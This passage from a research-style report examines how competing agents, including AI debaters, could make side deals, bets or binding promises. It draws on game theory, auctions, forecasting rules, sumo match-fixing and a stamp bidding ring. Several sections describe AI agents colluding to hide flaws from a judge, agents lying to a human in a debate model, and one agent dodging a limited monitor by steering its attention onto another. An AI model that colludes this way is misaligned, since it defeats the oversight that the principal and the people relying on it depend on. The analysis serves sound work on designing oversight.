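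Side payments therefore make small departures from zero-sum rewards much more dangerous. In this example, any shared penalty for confusing the judge, however small, lets both debaters gain from hiding the flaw. Without a shared penalty, Alice gains exactly as much from speaking as Bob loses, so the deal can't benefit both of them. This extension of the example is a calculation, not an experimental result.

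*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) deliberately makes debate a non-zero-sum game. It finds fake evidence, overconfident claims and near-verbatim repetition in debate transcripts. It instead asks debaters to supply missing evidence, check quotations and admit possible weaknesses in their own claims. In its theory, a debater's reward is the amount of information its message provides about the correct answer.

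If debaters were really rewarded for how much their messages reveal about the correct answer, cooperation between them would be welcome. But a principal who can't recognise the correct answer can't measure this, and would have to reward messages that merely look informative. The debaters might then cooperate to produce those instead. The approach is more promising when the principal can check the answers, or when the debaters already want to help, than when the principal relies on each debater to expose the other.

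### Goals outside the contest

Agents can also gain from a deal if they care about something besides the official reward, and their outside goals don't have to match. For example, if Alice wants computing time and Bob wants to win, Bob could give Alice some of his computing time in return for making the debate easy for him. This example doesn't show whether trained systems have such goals.

Even a very weak shared goal can matter. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models AI agents that know the correct answer to a question. Each agent mainly wants a human to choose the answer it gives, but also slightly prefers that the human be wrong. The question has two possible answers, and the correct one is slightly easier to support with evidence. The agents answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and argue only if they disagree. If several agents back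 the answer the human chooses, each of them has an equal chance of getting the reward.

With two agents, the first tells the truth because the second could otherwise give the correct answer, win the argument and take the whole reward. The second also tells the truth because it would lose by disagreeing.

With three agents, all of them lie. The side with two agents wins, so if the first two disagree, the third decides the result. It has the same chance of a reward on either side, so its slight preference for the human to be wrong leads it to lie. If the first agent told the truth, the second would therefore lie, knowing that the third would join it, because a one-in-two chance of the reward is better than a one-in-three chance. The first agent foresees this and lies too. Sornwanee proves that, under the model's assumptions, all agents answer correctly when their number is even and wrongly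 when it is odd.

In the two-agent case, truth-telling depends on the agents being unable to make a binding agreement. Suppose the reward is 10 points and each agent would give up 0.1 points for the human to be wrong. If both tell the truth, each expects 5 points but loses 0.1 because the human is right, which leaves 4.9. If both lie, each expects 5, so both would gain from a binding contract to lie. Without one, the second agent would break an agreement to lie by telling the truth, which would earn it 9.9. Sornwanee's model doesn't include contracts, and adding one would reverse its result for two agents.

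### More than two players

In a three-player zero-sum game, two players can both gain from a deal at the third's expense. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied how often this happens and whether AI agents learn to exploit it in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*.

"Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games" defines an alliance dilemma as a situation in which two players would do better by cooperating against a third, but each is tempted to betray the other or afraid of being betrayed. To estimate how common these dilemmas are, the researchers generated 1,000 random games in which three players each choose between two actions. In each game, they fixed one player's behaviour in 11 different ways and checked whether the other two faced a dilemma. They found that 54% of the games contained at least one. Of these, 12% were strict,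 meaning that steady cooperation also gave higher rewards than taking turns to exploit each other.

One of the simplest games that Hughes and colleagues studied is called Matching. If all three players choose the same action, each gets a third of a point. If one player differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get half a point each. So if the third player always chooses the same action, the other two should both choose the opposite one to get half a point each. In their experiments, ordinary learning agents copied the third player instead and got only a third of a point each.

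The agents did worse in a game called Odd One Out, where a player who differs from the other two takes the whole point. If the third player never changes its action, two allies can average three-eighths of a point each by copying that action three-quarters of the time. Learning agents tended towards never copying it, so they always matched each other. This made the third player the odd one out every time, and the allies got nothing.

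Hughes and colleagues then tried a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips and on each turn must either give one to another player or throw one away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins, and tied winners share one point. Two players who exchange chips can therefore get half a point each and leave the third with nothing. But a player who receives a chip does even better by not giving one back. The learning agents soon stopped giving chips, and all three tied with a third of a point each. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that copied another agent's moves, the copied agent learned to give. It could take advantage of a reliable partner, though it had not been able to get another learning agent to become one.

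A contract channel changed this. On each turn, an agent could name a partner, propose an action for that partner and promise an action of its own. If two agents made matching offers, the game forced both to keep their promises. When only two of the three agents had the channel, they consistently shared the win and shut out the third. When all three had it, they competed to sign contracts and threw away fewer chips. Across 50 games played after training, agents that signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips.

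Contracts also worked when the game punished agents for breaking them instead of enforcing them. An agent had six time steps to keep its promise and lost one point if it failed. At first, agents learned not to sign anything, because untrained agents broke their contracts by accident. So the researchers made them sign some contracts during training. The agents began with contracts to throw chips away and later discovered that contracts to exchange them were more valuable. They still gave less than under binding contracts, probably because some agents still broke their word.

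This experiment shows that learning agents can find profitable deals in a contest that is zero-sum overall, once something enforces the deals. The deals were contracts that specified actions, not bets on the result, and the agents were small neural networks, not language models. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied language models, which can negotiate in words. It ran over 1,100 games in which players negotiated privately while racing to complete secret objectives. The models were significantly more reliable partners than the people they played against. They also accepted 67.6% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for people.

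Two players with a common opponent can both gain from a one-way gift. Shah and Marden (2026), in *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games*, analyse a game in which two players fight separate contests against the same adversary, who divides a limited budget between them. In their example, the adversary has a budget of 1, Player 1 has 0.4 and competes for prizes worth 12, and Player 2 has 1.6 and competes for prizes worth 10. By their formulas, the players expect to win about 2.74 and 9.61. If Player 2 gives 0.2 units of its budget to Player 1, their expected winnings rise to 3.6 and 10. The gift makes Player 1 a bigger threat, so the adversary spends its whole budget on that contest and nothing against Player 2.

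*Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (Hakobyan, Shah and Marden, 2026) shows that such gifts can still be guaranteed to benefit both players when the players are unsure of the adversary's budget or of each other's. The nearest equivalent in AI oversight might be two agents watched by a monitor with limited time. One agent might escape scrutiny by helping the other in a way that draws the monitor's attention to the other, although neither paper studies monitors. A debate has only two debaters, but the principal also has something to lose, and the debaters' scores don't include that loss.

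## What do private contracts do to games, auctions and forecasting contests?

Private contracts often leave the contestants who sign them better off, and whoever runs the contest is usually worse off as a result. Economists and computer scientists have shown this for promises made before a game, bids in auctions and probability forecasts. Most of their results concern payments for particular actions rather than bets on who wins, although colluding forecasters do bet with each other. The evidence consists of proofs and a few simulations of simple learning programs, and none of it comes from AI debaters.

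### Promises that make cooperation stable

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) uses the version below, with Alice's payoff first in each pair.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
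|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Alice defects | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating, so both defect and each gets −1.

Now suppose each player signs a binding promise to pay the other 1 if the other cooperates. When both cooperate, the payments cancel and each still gets 0. If Alice defects while Bob cooperates, she gains 1 but owes him 1, so she also gets 0. Neither player now gains by defecting against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium. Promises of exactly 1 leave the players indifferent between their two actions, while promises of 1.1 would make both strictly prefer to cooperate.

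The debate with costly effort has the same structure. Each debater gains 1.25 points by trying, whatever the other does, but both end up with more if neither tries. If each promised the other 1.5 points for making no effort, neither would try. Unlike a side bet, this deal would require each debater to see how hard the other had worked.

Players may be able to reach a deal without any way to pay each other. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) studies contracts under which a player who defects loses some of its own payoff and nobody receives it. In one example, two suspects each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets ten years. Before the interrogation, they agree that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years. A suspect who confesses would then serve six years instead of one if the other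 stays silent, and eleven instead of ten if the other confesses. Both therefore stay silent, and neither serves the extra time. So a principal could not rule out a deal between two agents by blocking all transfers between them if each agent could commit to harming itself.

### Promises that make things worse

Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, showed that binding promises do not always lead to the best outcome for the players, even when the players know all the relevant facts and contracts cost nothing to write.

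To illustrate the problem, Geffner and colleagues use a lopsided version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Driver 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The drivers get the most in total, 3, when Driver 1 swerves and Driver 2 goes straight. Driver 1 would rather go straight while Driver 2 swerves, because Driver 1 then gets 2 instead of 1. So Driver 1 promises Driver 2 a payment of 20 if Driver 1 swerves and Driver 2 goes straight.

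The promise cuts Driver 1's payoff from that outcome to −19, which is worse than a crash. Driver 1 will now go straight whatever Driver 2 does, so Driver 2 has to swerve. Driver 1 gets 2, Driver 2 gets nothing, and their total falls from 3 to 2. Any promise above 11 would have had the same effect.

Driver 1 never pays the 20. A promise can therefore change what players do without leaving any trace in a record of payments.

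Driver 2 could have cancelled the promise by promising to return the 20. But Driver 2 would have had to anticipate the promise, because players in Jackson and Wilkie's model announce their promises simultaneously, as *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) points out. The same paper describes an extension by Ellingsen and Paltseva in which players can also propose contracts for others to sign or reject. A side bet is closer to this kind of contract because both debaters have to accept its terms.

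### Small promises in stages

Geffner and colleagues' remedy is to limit how much a player can promise at once. Players make public, binding promises over several rounds, adding only a small amount in each. After every round they vote on whether to continue, and the promising ends if anyone votes to stop. They then play the game, bound by all the promises made so far.

In one example, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 0. If they choose differently, each gets −2. If both choose B, Player 1 gets 10 and Player 2 gets −3. Without contracts, both choose A, although if both chose B, they would have a total of 7 to share.

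If Player 1 could make one promise of any size, it would offer Player 2 just 1 for choosing B. That raises Player 2's payoff when both choose B from −3 to −2, the same as it would get by switching to A. Both choosing B is now an equilibrium, but it leaves Player 2 with −2 instead of the 0 it had before.

With a limit of 1 per round, Player 1 can instead promise 1 in each of six rounds, until both choosing B gives the players 4 and 3. If either player deviates, they stop and both choose A. This threat is credible because both choosing A remains an equilibrium. A player who switches to B alone loses 2, and no single round of promises can make up for that. Player 1 might prefer to stop after the first round and collect 9, but it expects that Player 2 would then choose A.

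The limit also makes the threat in Chicken ineffective. Driver 1 can add only 1 per round to its promise, so it would need twelve rounds to promise more than 11, and Driver 2 could end the process after the first.

Geffner and colleagues prove a general result for games with finitely many players and actions. Start from an equilibrium that gives each player *i* a payoff of *u*ᵢ, and let *W* be the largest total the players could get. Choose any division of *W* that gives every player strictly more than before:

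*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ = *W*, with *x*ᵢ > *u*ᵢ for every player.

For some limit on promises, the staged process then has an equilibrium that gives the players exactly these payoffs.

The original equilibrium must remain an equilibrium when the payoffs change slightly. In one of Geffner and colleagues' counterexamples, both players get 5 in equilibrium, but either could switch to another action and still get 5. One player can then break the equilibrium with a tiny promise and a tiny penalty on itself, forcing an outcome where it gets at least 9 and the other gets about 2.

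The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it. They may disagree about how to divide the gains, and the promises may create new, worse equilibria. Geffner and colleagues think these problems are manageable, because players can agree on a default such as an equal split, and anyone can stop after the first small round. Their paper gives no explicit formula for how small the limit has to be, and a smaller limit means more rounds.

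The largest total in the theorem includes only the players' payoffs. The theorem is no use to two debaters who share a fixed total of points and care about nothing else, because they cannot increase it. If effort lowers their payoffs, their largest total is the 10 points they share when neither tries, and staged promises could help them reach it. A principal who relies on two agents to oppose each other would not want to provide a process for making such promises.

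### Learning agents that pay each other

The players discussed so far reason about the contracts they sign. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) instead studies programs that learn from their rewards, which is closer to how developers train AI agents. Its main example is online advertising, where automated agents may bid in thousands or millions of auctions an hour. Each user first sets a payment policy, which fixes how much the user's agent pays the others after each round, depending on what everyone did. The agents then play many rounds and learn which actions earn the highest rewards.

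Kolumbus and colleagues assume that the agents are no-regret learners. An agent's regret compares what it earned with what it would have earned by repeating its best single action in every round. If the agent chose *a*ₜ in round *t* and the others chose *b*ₜ, its regret after *T* rounds is

maxₐ Σₜ *u*(*a*, *b*ₜ) − Σₜ *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ).

For a no-regret learner, this gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. Such an agent eventually almost never uses an action that always does worse than some other action.

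Kolumbus and colleagues begin with an uneven prisoner's dilemma.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| Agent 1 defects | 2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Without payments, both agents learn to defect and each earns 1/3. If User 1's agent pays Agent 2 slightly more than 1/3 whenever Agent 2 cooperates, Agent 2 earns more by cooperating, whatever Agent 1 does. It earns slightly more than 1 instead of 1 when Agent 1 cooperates, and slightly more than 1/3 instead of 1/3 when Agent 1 defects. Agent 2 therefore learns to cooperate, while Agent 1 goes on defecting.

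User 1 ends up with almost 5/3 and User 2 with slightly more than 1/3. The payment triples their total from 2/3 to 2, but User 1, who makes the payment, gets nearly all of the gain.

User 2 might respond by paying Agent 1 to cooperate. To prevent this, User 1 can set a policy that makes Agent 1 pay a huge sum whenever it cooperates. Like the promise in Chicken, this policy makes one of the promiser's own options unattractive, and User 1 almost never has to pay.

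Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in a two-player game, every equilibrium with payments leaves both users at least as well off as they would be without payments, because a user who would otherwise lose can cancel the arrangement by paying the money back. With three or more players, someone outside the arrangement may have no profitable way to cancel it.

They also show that in many games at least one user gains by introducing payments, so an arrangement without payments is unstable. This does not apply to a two-player contest in which the players' points always add up to the same total, because the payer has nothing to gain.

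These payments can depend on the combined actions of all the agents, and the analysis assumes that users know each other's payoffs. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) proposes simpler payments and a way to learn them without that knowledge.

Some agents may refuse any payment to act against their goal. *Endogenous games with goals* (Turrini, 2018) models artificial agents that put an assigned goal first and consider costs only when the goal isn't at stake. In one example, an agent doesn't care whether its light switch is on or off, but turning it on costs 5 and turning it off costs 4. A second agent needs the switch on, so it offers to pay 3 of the cost, lowering it to 2, and the first agent accepts. If turning the switch on had defeated the first agent's goal, it would have refused any offer. Similarly, a debater that put winning first would refuse any payment to lose, though it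 might still sell favours that didn't affect its chances of winning.

### Auctions in which bidders pay each other

The seller in an auction does not know what the item is worth to the bidders and relies on their rivalry to raise the price, much as the principal of a debate relies on rivalry to expose mistakes. Human bidding rings suppress the rivalry between bidders, and Kolumbus and colleagues show how payments between learning agents can do the same.

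In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 1 to the stronger bidder and 0.5 to the weaker one. If each bids what the item is worth to them, the stronger bidder wins and pays 0.5.

The stronger bidder's user can now add two rules. The first pays the weaker bidder's agent a tiny amount each time it bids zero. The second makes the stronger bidder's own agent pay its rival a huge penalty for any bid other than 1, so the agent learns always to bid 1. The weaker bidder cannot profitably beat that bid, so even a tiny payment is enough to make it bid zero. The stronger bidder then wins every auction and pays the seller nothing. The second rule also makes it too expensive for the rival to bribe the stronger bidder's agent to bid low.

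Kolumbus and colleagues prove that such an arrangement is an approximate equilibrium with any number of bidders, provided that the two highest valuations differ. In this equilibrium, the seller's revenue per auction falls to zero in the long run. It is only one possible equilibrium, so the theorem does not imply that revenue always disappears.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Without payments between bidders, a broad class of learning agents can settle only on the outcome where the stronger bidder wins with a bid of about 0.5. The stronger bidder gains about 0.5 and the weaker bidder gets nothing.

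Suppose the stronger bidder pays its rival an amount η whenever the rival bids zero. Write *v*₁ for the item's value to the stronger bidder and *v*₂ for its value to the weaker one. Both agents then vary their bids between 0 and *v*₂ − η. The stronger bidder bids *x* or less with probability η/(*v*₂ − *x*), so a rival that bids *x* expects to earn

(*v*₂ − *x*) · η/(*v*₂ − *x*) = η.

This is the same amount the weaker bidder receives for bidding zero, so it is indifferent between all the bids in this range. It bids zero with probability (*v*₁ − *v*₂ + η)/*v*₁.

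The stronger bidder earns *v*₁ − *v*₂ + η from the auction on average, whichever bid in the range it makes. It also pays η each time its rival bids zero, which leaves

(*v*₁ − *v*₂ + η) · (1 − η/*v*₁).

A larger payment weakens the competition but costs the stronger bidder more. Its best choice is η = *v*₂/2, half of what the item is worth to the rival. If the item is worth 1 to the stronger bidder and 0.5 to the rival, the stronger bidder offers the rival 0.25 to bid zero, and the rival does so three-quarters of the time.

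| Auction, with values of 1 and 0.5 | Stronger bidder gets | Weaker bidder gets | Seller gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either type, at the competitive price | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Second-price, with payments | almost 1 | almost 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| First-price, with payments | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

In the first-price auction, both bidders gain and the seller loses about four-fifths of its revenue. The total falls because the weaker bidder now wins about 18% of the time, although the item is worth less to it. *Paying to Do Better* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, calculates that the total never falls by more than about 9%, whatever the item is worth to each bidder. It also notes that the seller always loses more than half of its revenue, because no bid exceeds half the old price.

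The figures in the table are for the case where only the stronger bidder pays. Kolumbus and colleagues also prove that when both users can set payment policies, in every equilibrium with two bidders, both users are better off than without payments and the seller earns less. In simulations of 100,000 auctions, agents using a standard learning algorithm bid much as the theory predicts, though these agents were simple programs that chose numbers, not language models.

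The seller in these models cannot respond, but a principal who expected its agents to sign contracts with each other might change the prizes or the rules.

### Forecasters who agree on a report

A principal may also want several agents to estimate the probability of an event, and reward each for accuracy. A common method is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between its forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and reports *r* expects a penalty of

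*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*².

This is smallest when *r* = *p*, so a forecaster acting alone does best by reporting its true belief. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper.

Suppose Carol believes the probability is 0.4 and Dan believes it is 0.8. They can report honestly, or they can both report the average, 0.6.

| | Total penalty if the event happens | Total penalty if it doesn't |
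|---|---|---|
| Honest reports of 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 | 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 |
| Both report 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Sharing a report saves them 0.08 whatever happens, even if neither knows anything about the event. For any group, the saving is the sum of the squared distances between the members' beliefs and their average, here 0.2² + 0.2². They gain more by hiding a larger disagreement. With beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8, they would have saved 0.18, nine times as much as with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6.

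Carol and Dan need a side bet to divide the gain. If the event happens, Carol gains 0.20 from the shared report and Dan loses 0.12. If it doesn't, Dan gains 0.28 and Carol loses 0.20. They can agree that Carol pays Dan 0.16 if the event happens and Dan pays Carol 0.24 if it doesn't. Each is then better off by 0.04 in both cases. Carol and Dan are betting on the event, whereas the debaters would bet on the verdict.

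Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, call such a guaranteed gain arbitrage and prove that every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event allows it whenever the colluding forecasters disagree. Under some rules, the forecasters must agree on a number other than their average to guarantee a gain. For example, under the spherical rule, two forecasters whose probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4 always gain by both reporting 0.275, but they may lose by both reporting their average, 0.25.

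Colluding forecasters must tell each other their beliefs to find their shared report, and each might try to gain by lying. Chun and Shachter find that, under the Brier score, honesty within the group is an equilibrium if each member expects the others' average belief to match its own and the members divide the gain according to their stakes.

Forecasters can collude without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a website that collects people's forecasts, submits the average on behalf of each person, pays them what their own forecasts would have earned, and keeps the difference. A company that ran several AI forecasters for the same principal could do the same without telling them.

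The principal pays more for these forecasts and learns less from them. It sees two forecasters who agree on 0.6 when they actually disagree widely. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, point out that the principal can then no longer tell whether to consult more experts, and can't give extra weight to those it trusts or learn who is usually right. It also can't reliably infer the forecasters' beliefs from their reports. If three forecasters believe 40%, 50% and 90%, they are guaranteed a profit from any shared report between 54.6% and 63.7%. However, if the principal used the Brier score and wanted only the average belief, it would lose no information it needed when the forecasters reported that average.

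### Attempts to repair the scoring rules

With two forecasters, the principal can remove the incentive to collude by paying each its own score minus the other's. The two rewards always add up to zero, so the pair can't gain by sharing a report. Honesty is still best for a forecaster acting alone, because its report doesn't affect the other's score. Neyman and Roughgarden describe this payment rule as the straightforward solution for two forecasters, and it relies on the same idea as debate.

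The repair fails with more forecasters, because some of them can collude against the rest. Chun and Shachter analyse payments that compare each forecaster's score with the group's average. If Carol and Dan are two of four forecasters with equal stakes, they still gain 0.04 between them by submitting the same report, and the other two each lose 0.02. Making the contest zero-sum therefore protects the principal's budget, but not the honest forecasters or the quality of the reports.

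*Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) offers two partial solutions. The first is strictly proper and prevents arbitrage if forecasters can't report probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The second lets them report any probability but gives a weaker incentive for honesty. Neyman and Roughgarden note that the first needs extremely large payments when the range of allowed reports is wide. Scaling the payments down would leave almost no reward for honesty over most of that range.

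Neyman and Roughgarden's rule works without this restriction. With *m* forecasters, each receives its own Brier-type score, minus (*m* − 1)² times the score that the others' average forecast would have earned, plus α times the probability that this average gave to the actual outcome, where α must be negative or large enough. The first two terms make a coalition's total reward depend only on the sum of its members' reports, so members gain nothing by moving their reports closer together while keeping the sum the same. The last term ensures that changing the sum lowers the coalition's reward under at least one outcome, so no coalition can be certain of a profit.

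But a coalition may still expect to gain. Suppose three forecasters all believe an event has a 50% chance, and all report that it is certain. By Neyman and Roughgarden's formula, each expects to receive 1.5 more than by telling the truth, but will receive less if one of the two outcomes occurs. Forecasters who don't mind risk would take this gamble. The principal would then get a confident false forecast, which may be worse than an average that hides disagreement.

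*Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) proposes to prevent these gambles too, by pairing forecasters at random and paying each its own score minus its partner's. The proof works for colluders paired with each other, because their rewards add up to zero. But Carol and Dan may each draw someone else. Their partners' reports then stay the same, so sharing a report of 0.6 again raises Carol and Dan's total reward by 0.08 whatever the outcome, and lowers their partners' total by the same amount. With four forecasters, this happens two-thirds of the time. Otherwise Carol and Dan are paired together, and sharing a report leaves their total reward unchanged, so they have every reason to agree on one before the draw.

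## What happens when human competitors can pay or bet on each other?

Human competitors do make side deals when both can gain, and some of these deals have lasted for many years. Sumo wrestling and stamp auctions provide evidence on payments between contestants, while executive pay provides evidence on bets with outsiders. Sports and poker have rules for both. All of this evidence concerns people, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy.

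### Sumo wrestlers who need one more win

In the top ranks of Japanese sumo, 66 wrestlers fight 15 bouts each in a tournament. Those who win at least eight rise in the official ranking, which determines their salary, and the rest fall. Duggan and Levitt, in *Winning Isn’t Everything*, calculated that the eighth win is worth about 11 places in the ranking, while any other win is worth about three. They valued each place at roughly $3,000 a year.

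Suppose a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses meets one with eight wins and six losses on the last day. By these figures, the first would gain about $33,000 a year by winning, and the second would lose about $9,000 by losing. They can share the difference of about $24,000 if the second lets the first win. Both can gain from this deal even if neither dislikes risk or wants to save effort, because the ranking rule makes the same win worth more to one of them.

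Duggan and Levitt examined over 32,000 sumo bouts, almost all of those fought in the top ranks from January 1989 to January 2000. If all wrestlers were equally good, 19.6% would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. The actual figures were 12.2% and 26.0%. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win got it about 25 percentage points more often than expected. Fixing an even bout raises the chosen winner's chance from 50% to 100%, so if fixing explains the whole excess, about half of these bouts were fixed.

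To test whether wrestlers who needed a win were just trying harder, Duggan and Levitt looked at the next time the same two wrestlers met. Those who had got the win they needed then won about 10 percentage points less often than in their other bouts with that opponent. By the meeting after that, their results were back to normal. Wrestlers who had needed a win and lost showed no dip. A returned favour explains why only the winners did worse the next time, whereas extra effort on the last day would not explain it.

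Other results are also evidence against the effort explanation. Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 colleagues as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the 29 met and one needed the win, he won 26 percentage points more often than usual. Bouts involving any of the 14 showed no significant excess of wins. The excess also disappeared when the opponent was competing for one of the tournament's special prizes and so had more to lose. It disappeared again in three tournaments held while the press was covering allegations of match-fixing. Three tournaments is a small sample, but the combined evidence is strong.

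No court would have enforced these deals, but the wrestlers could rely on meeting again, as 74% of these pairs did within a year. Their stables, the groups in which they live and train, also seem to have arranged some of the exchanges. When wrestlers from two stables did unusually well against each other in bouts they needed to win, other wrestlers from the same two stables tended to do so too. Duggan and Levitt estimate that returned favours made up for only about two-thirds of the extra wins. They infer that the winners also paid in some other way, but had no evidence for the rumoured cash payments.

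More direct evidence came in 2011 from text messages that pointed to match-fixing. Police had found them on phones seized from wrestlers during an investigation into illegal gambling (The World, 2016).

The sumo deals are most relevant to AI contests with a threshold and repeated meetings. If a principal kept only debaters that won at least eight of 15 debates, a debater with seven wins could ask an opponent that already had eight to lose, and offer to lose a later debate in return. Both would have to recognise each other and remember the deal, which is hard for agents that start each debate with no memory of the last. The debaters could trade wins without using money or messaging an outsider.

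### The stamp dealers' private auction

Asker (2010), in *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel*, used detailed records to reconstruct a ring of 11 wholesale stamp dealers who colluded at auctions, mostly in New York, for 15 to 20 years until 1997. His data cover 1,781 lots over about a year and come from faxes and notes kept by one member, whom the others knew for his fear of missing a payment.

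Before each public auction, the dealers held a private one. Each dealer sent sealed bids to an agent, a taxi and limousine driver the ring paid $30 an hour. The highest private bidder for a lot won the right to own it if the ring bought it. The driver, or another agent he arranged, then usually bid for that dealer at the public auction, up to the dealer's private bid.

If the ring bought the lot, the private winner paid the others for staying out. In June 1997, the ring bought one lot at Sotheby's for $6,750, and the payments were as follows.

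| Dealer | Private bid | Side payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | pays $625.00 |
| G | $8,000 | receives $437.50 |
| B | $7,500 | receives $187.50 |
| J | $5,100 | none |

J got nothing because J had bid less than the public price. B's bid was $750 above that price. A kept half of the $750, and B and G split the other half, getting $187.50 each. G had bid $500 more than B, so A kept half of the $500 as well and gave G the other $250. The ring added up these payments and settled them every quarter.

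A dealer who lost the private auction could therefore still make money, so the arrangement worked partly as a hedge. But it also required the losers to stay out of the public auction. Dealers who didn't much want the stamps took part for the payments. One of them testified that his aim was to "make money from these people as opposed to actually buying the stamps". He received $22,251 more than he paid during the year.

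Dealers bid more than the stamps were worth to them because a higher private bid brought a larger payment. Asker estimates that a typical strong dealer who valued a lot at $800 bid $877. The winning private bid also set the ring's limit in the public auction, so the ring sometimes paid too much.

This makes the harm to sellers smaller than it first appears. Asker estimated the harm for lots on which exactly two ring members had bid privately. Comparing the second private bid with the public price suggests that sellers lost an average of $74 on each lot the ring won. After he allowed for the inflated bids, the estimated loss fell to between $27 and $37. On some lots the ring pushed the price above the competitive level, which helped the seller.

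The ring also harmed honest bidders outside it. They lost some lots they valued more than any ring member did, and paid inflated prices for others. Asker thinks their losses were probably at least as large as the sellers', although his data on them are weaker because he could not see how many outsiders bid.

The ring could easily enforce its agreement because its own agent did most of the public bidding. A dealer could not secretly break the agreement through that agent, and the threat of exclusion may have discouraged dealers from cheating in other ways. In its early years, the ring expelled one member for failing to pay and another because he seemed interested only in collecting payments. It collapsed when a stamp dealer outside the ring alerted the authorities.

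For AI agents, a short program could do the driver's job of comparing bids and working out the payments. But collusion in a debate is less likely to end the way the ring did. An outside dealer had lost business and had a reason to complain, whereas a debate has only two contestants, so if both are in the deal, no losing rival is left to report it.

Bidding rings can also collude without payments. Pesendorfer (2000), in *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions*, examined firms convicted of rigging bids for school milk contracts in Florida and Texas during the 1980s. One cartel paid members not to bid, while the other divided the market among its members. Both arrangements came close to the best a cartel could do, provided there were enough contracts to share. A principal that runs many contests between the same agents therefore can't prevent this kind of collusion just by blocking transfers.

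### Executives who bet against their own shares

Companies pay executives partly in shares so that the executives gain when the company does well and lose when it does badly. An executive can undo this by betting against the share price, much as Alice could buy contracts on Bob from outside traders.

An early example is the 1994 deal between Lorne Weil, chief executive of Autotote, and Bankers Trust, which covered 500,000 of his shares, worth $13.4 million. Weil gave the bank any rise in their value. In exchange, the bank protected him against any fall and paid him a return tied to a standard interest rate. He no longer gained or lost from changes in the price of those shares, which later fell by 20%.

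The zero-cost collar, which is more common, removes only part of the executive's exposure to the share price. The executive is protected from losses below a floor price and in exchange gives up gains above a ceiling, but still gains and loses with the other shareholders between the two. *Managerial Ownership, Incentive Contracting, and the Use of Zero-Cost Collars* (Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon, 2001) found that collars and swaps like Weil's reduced insiders' effective ownership by about 25% on average.

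*Insiders' Use of Hedging Instruments* (Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy, 2009), a larger study, covers over 2,000 hedges that insiders at more than 900 US firms reported between 1996 and 2006. Insiders who used collars covered 31% of their holdings on average. Their companies' shares did 40% better than those of similar companies in the year before a collar and 22% worse in the year after.

The executives may have hedged because they already knew that bad news was coming, so this fall does not show that they stopped trying. Bettis and colleagues found several signs of such advance knowledge. The hedging executives' companies were more likely to face shareholder lawsuits and to correct their accounts later. Insiders had less scope to time their hedges when they used exchange funds, which pool the shares of many companies and can take months to set up. After those hedges, the company's shares did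 11% better than those of similar companies. Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy (2015) also concluded, in *Why Do Insiders Hedge Their Ownership?*, that insiders timed collars strategically, though their motives for hedging varied.

The US Congress responded in 2010 by requiring disclosure rather than banning hedges. The details are in *Disclosure of Hedging by Employees, Officers and Directors*, a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. The rule took effect in 2019 and requires companies to describe any policy on hedging by employees and directors. Companies without a policy must disclose that or state that they generally allow hedging.

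In 2017, 97 of a sample of 100 S&P 500 companies already disclosed a policy on hedging by their top executives, compared with only 7 of 100 of the smallest companies. Nearly all the disclosed policies banned or restricted hedging. A 2026 proposal to reduce disclosure requirements appears to leave the hedging disclosure rule in place. *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, does not list the rule among the requirements to be dropped.

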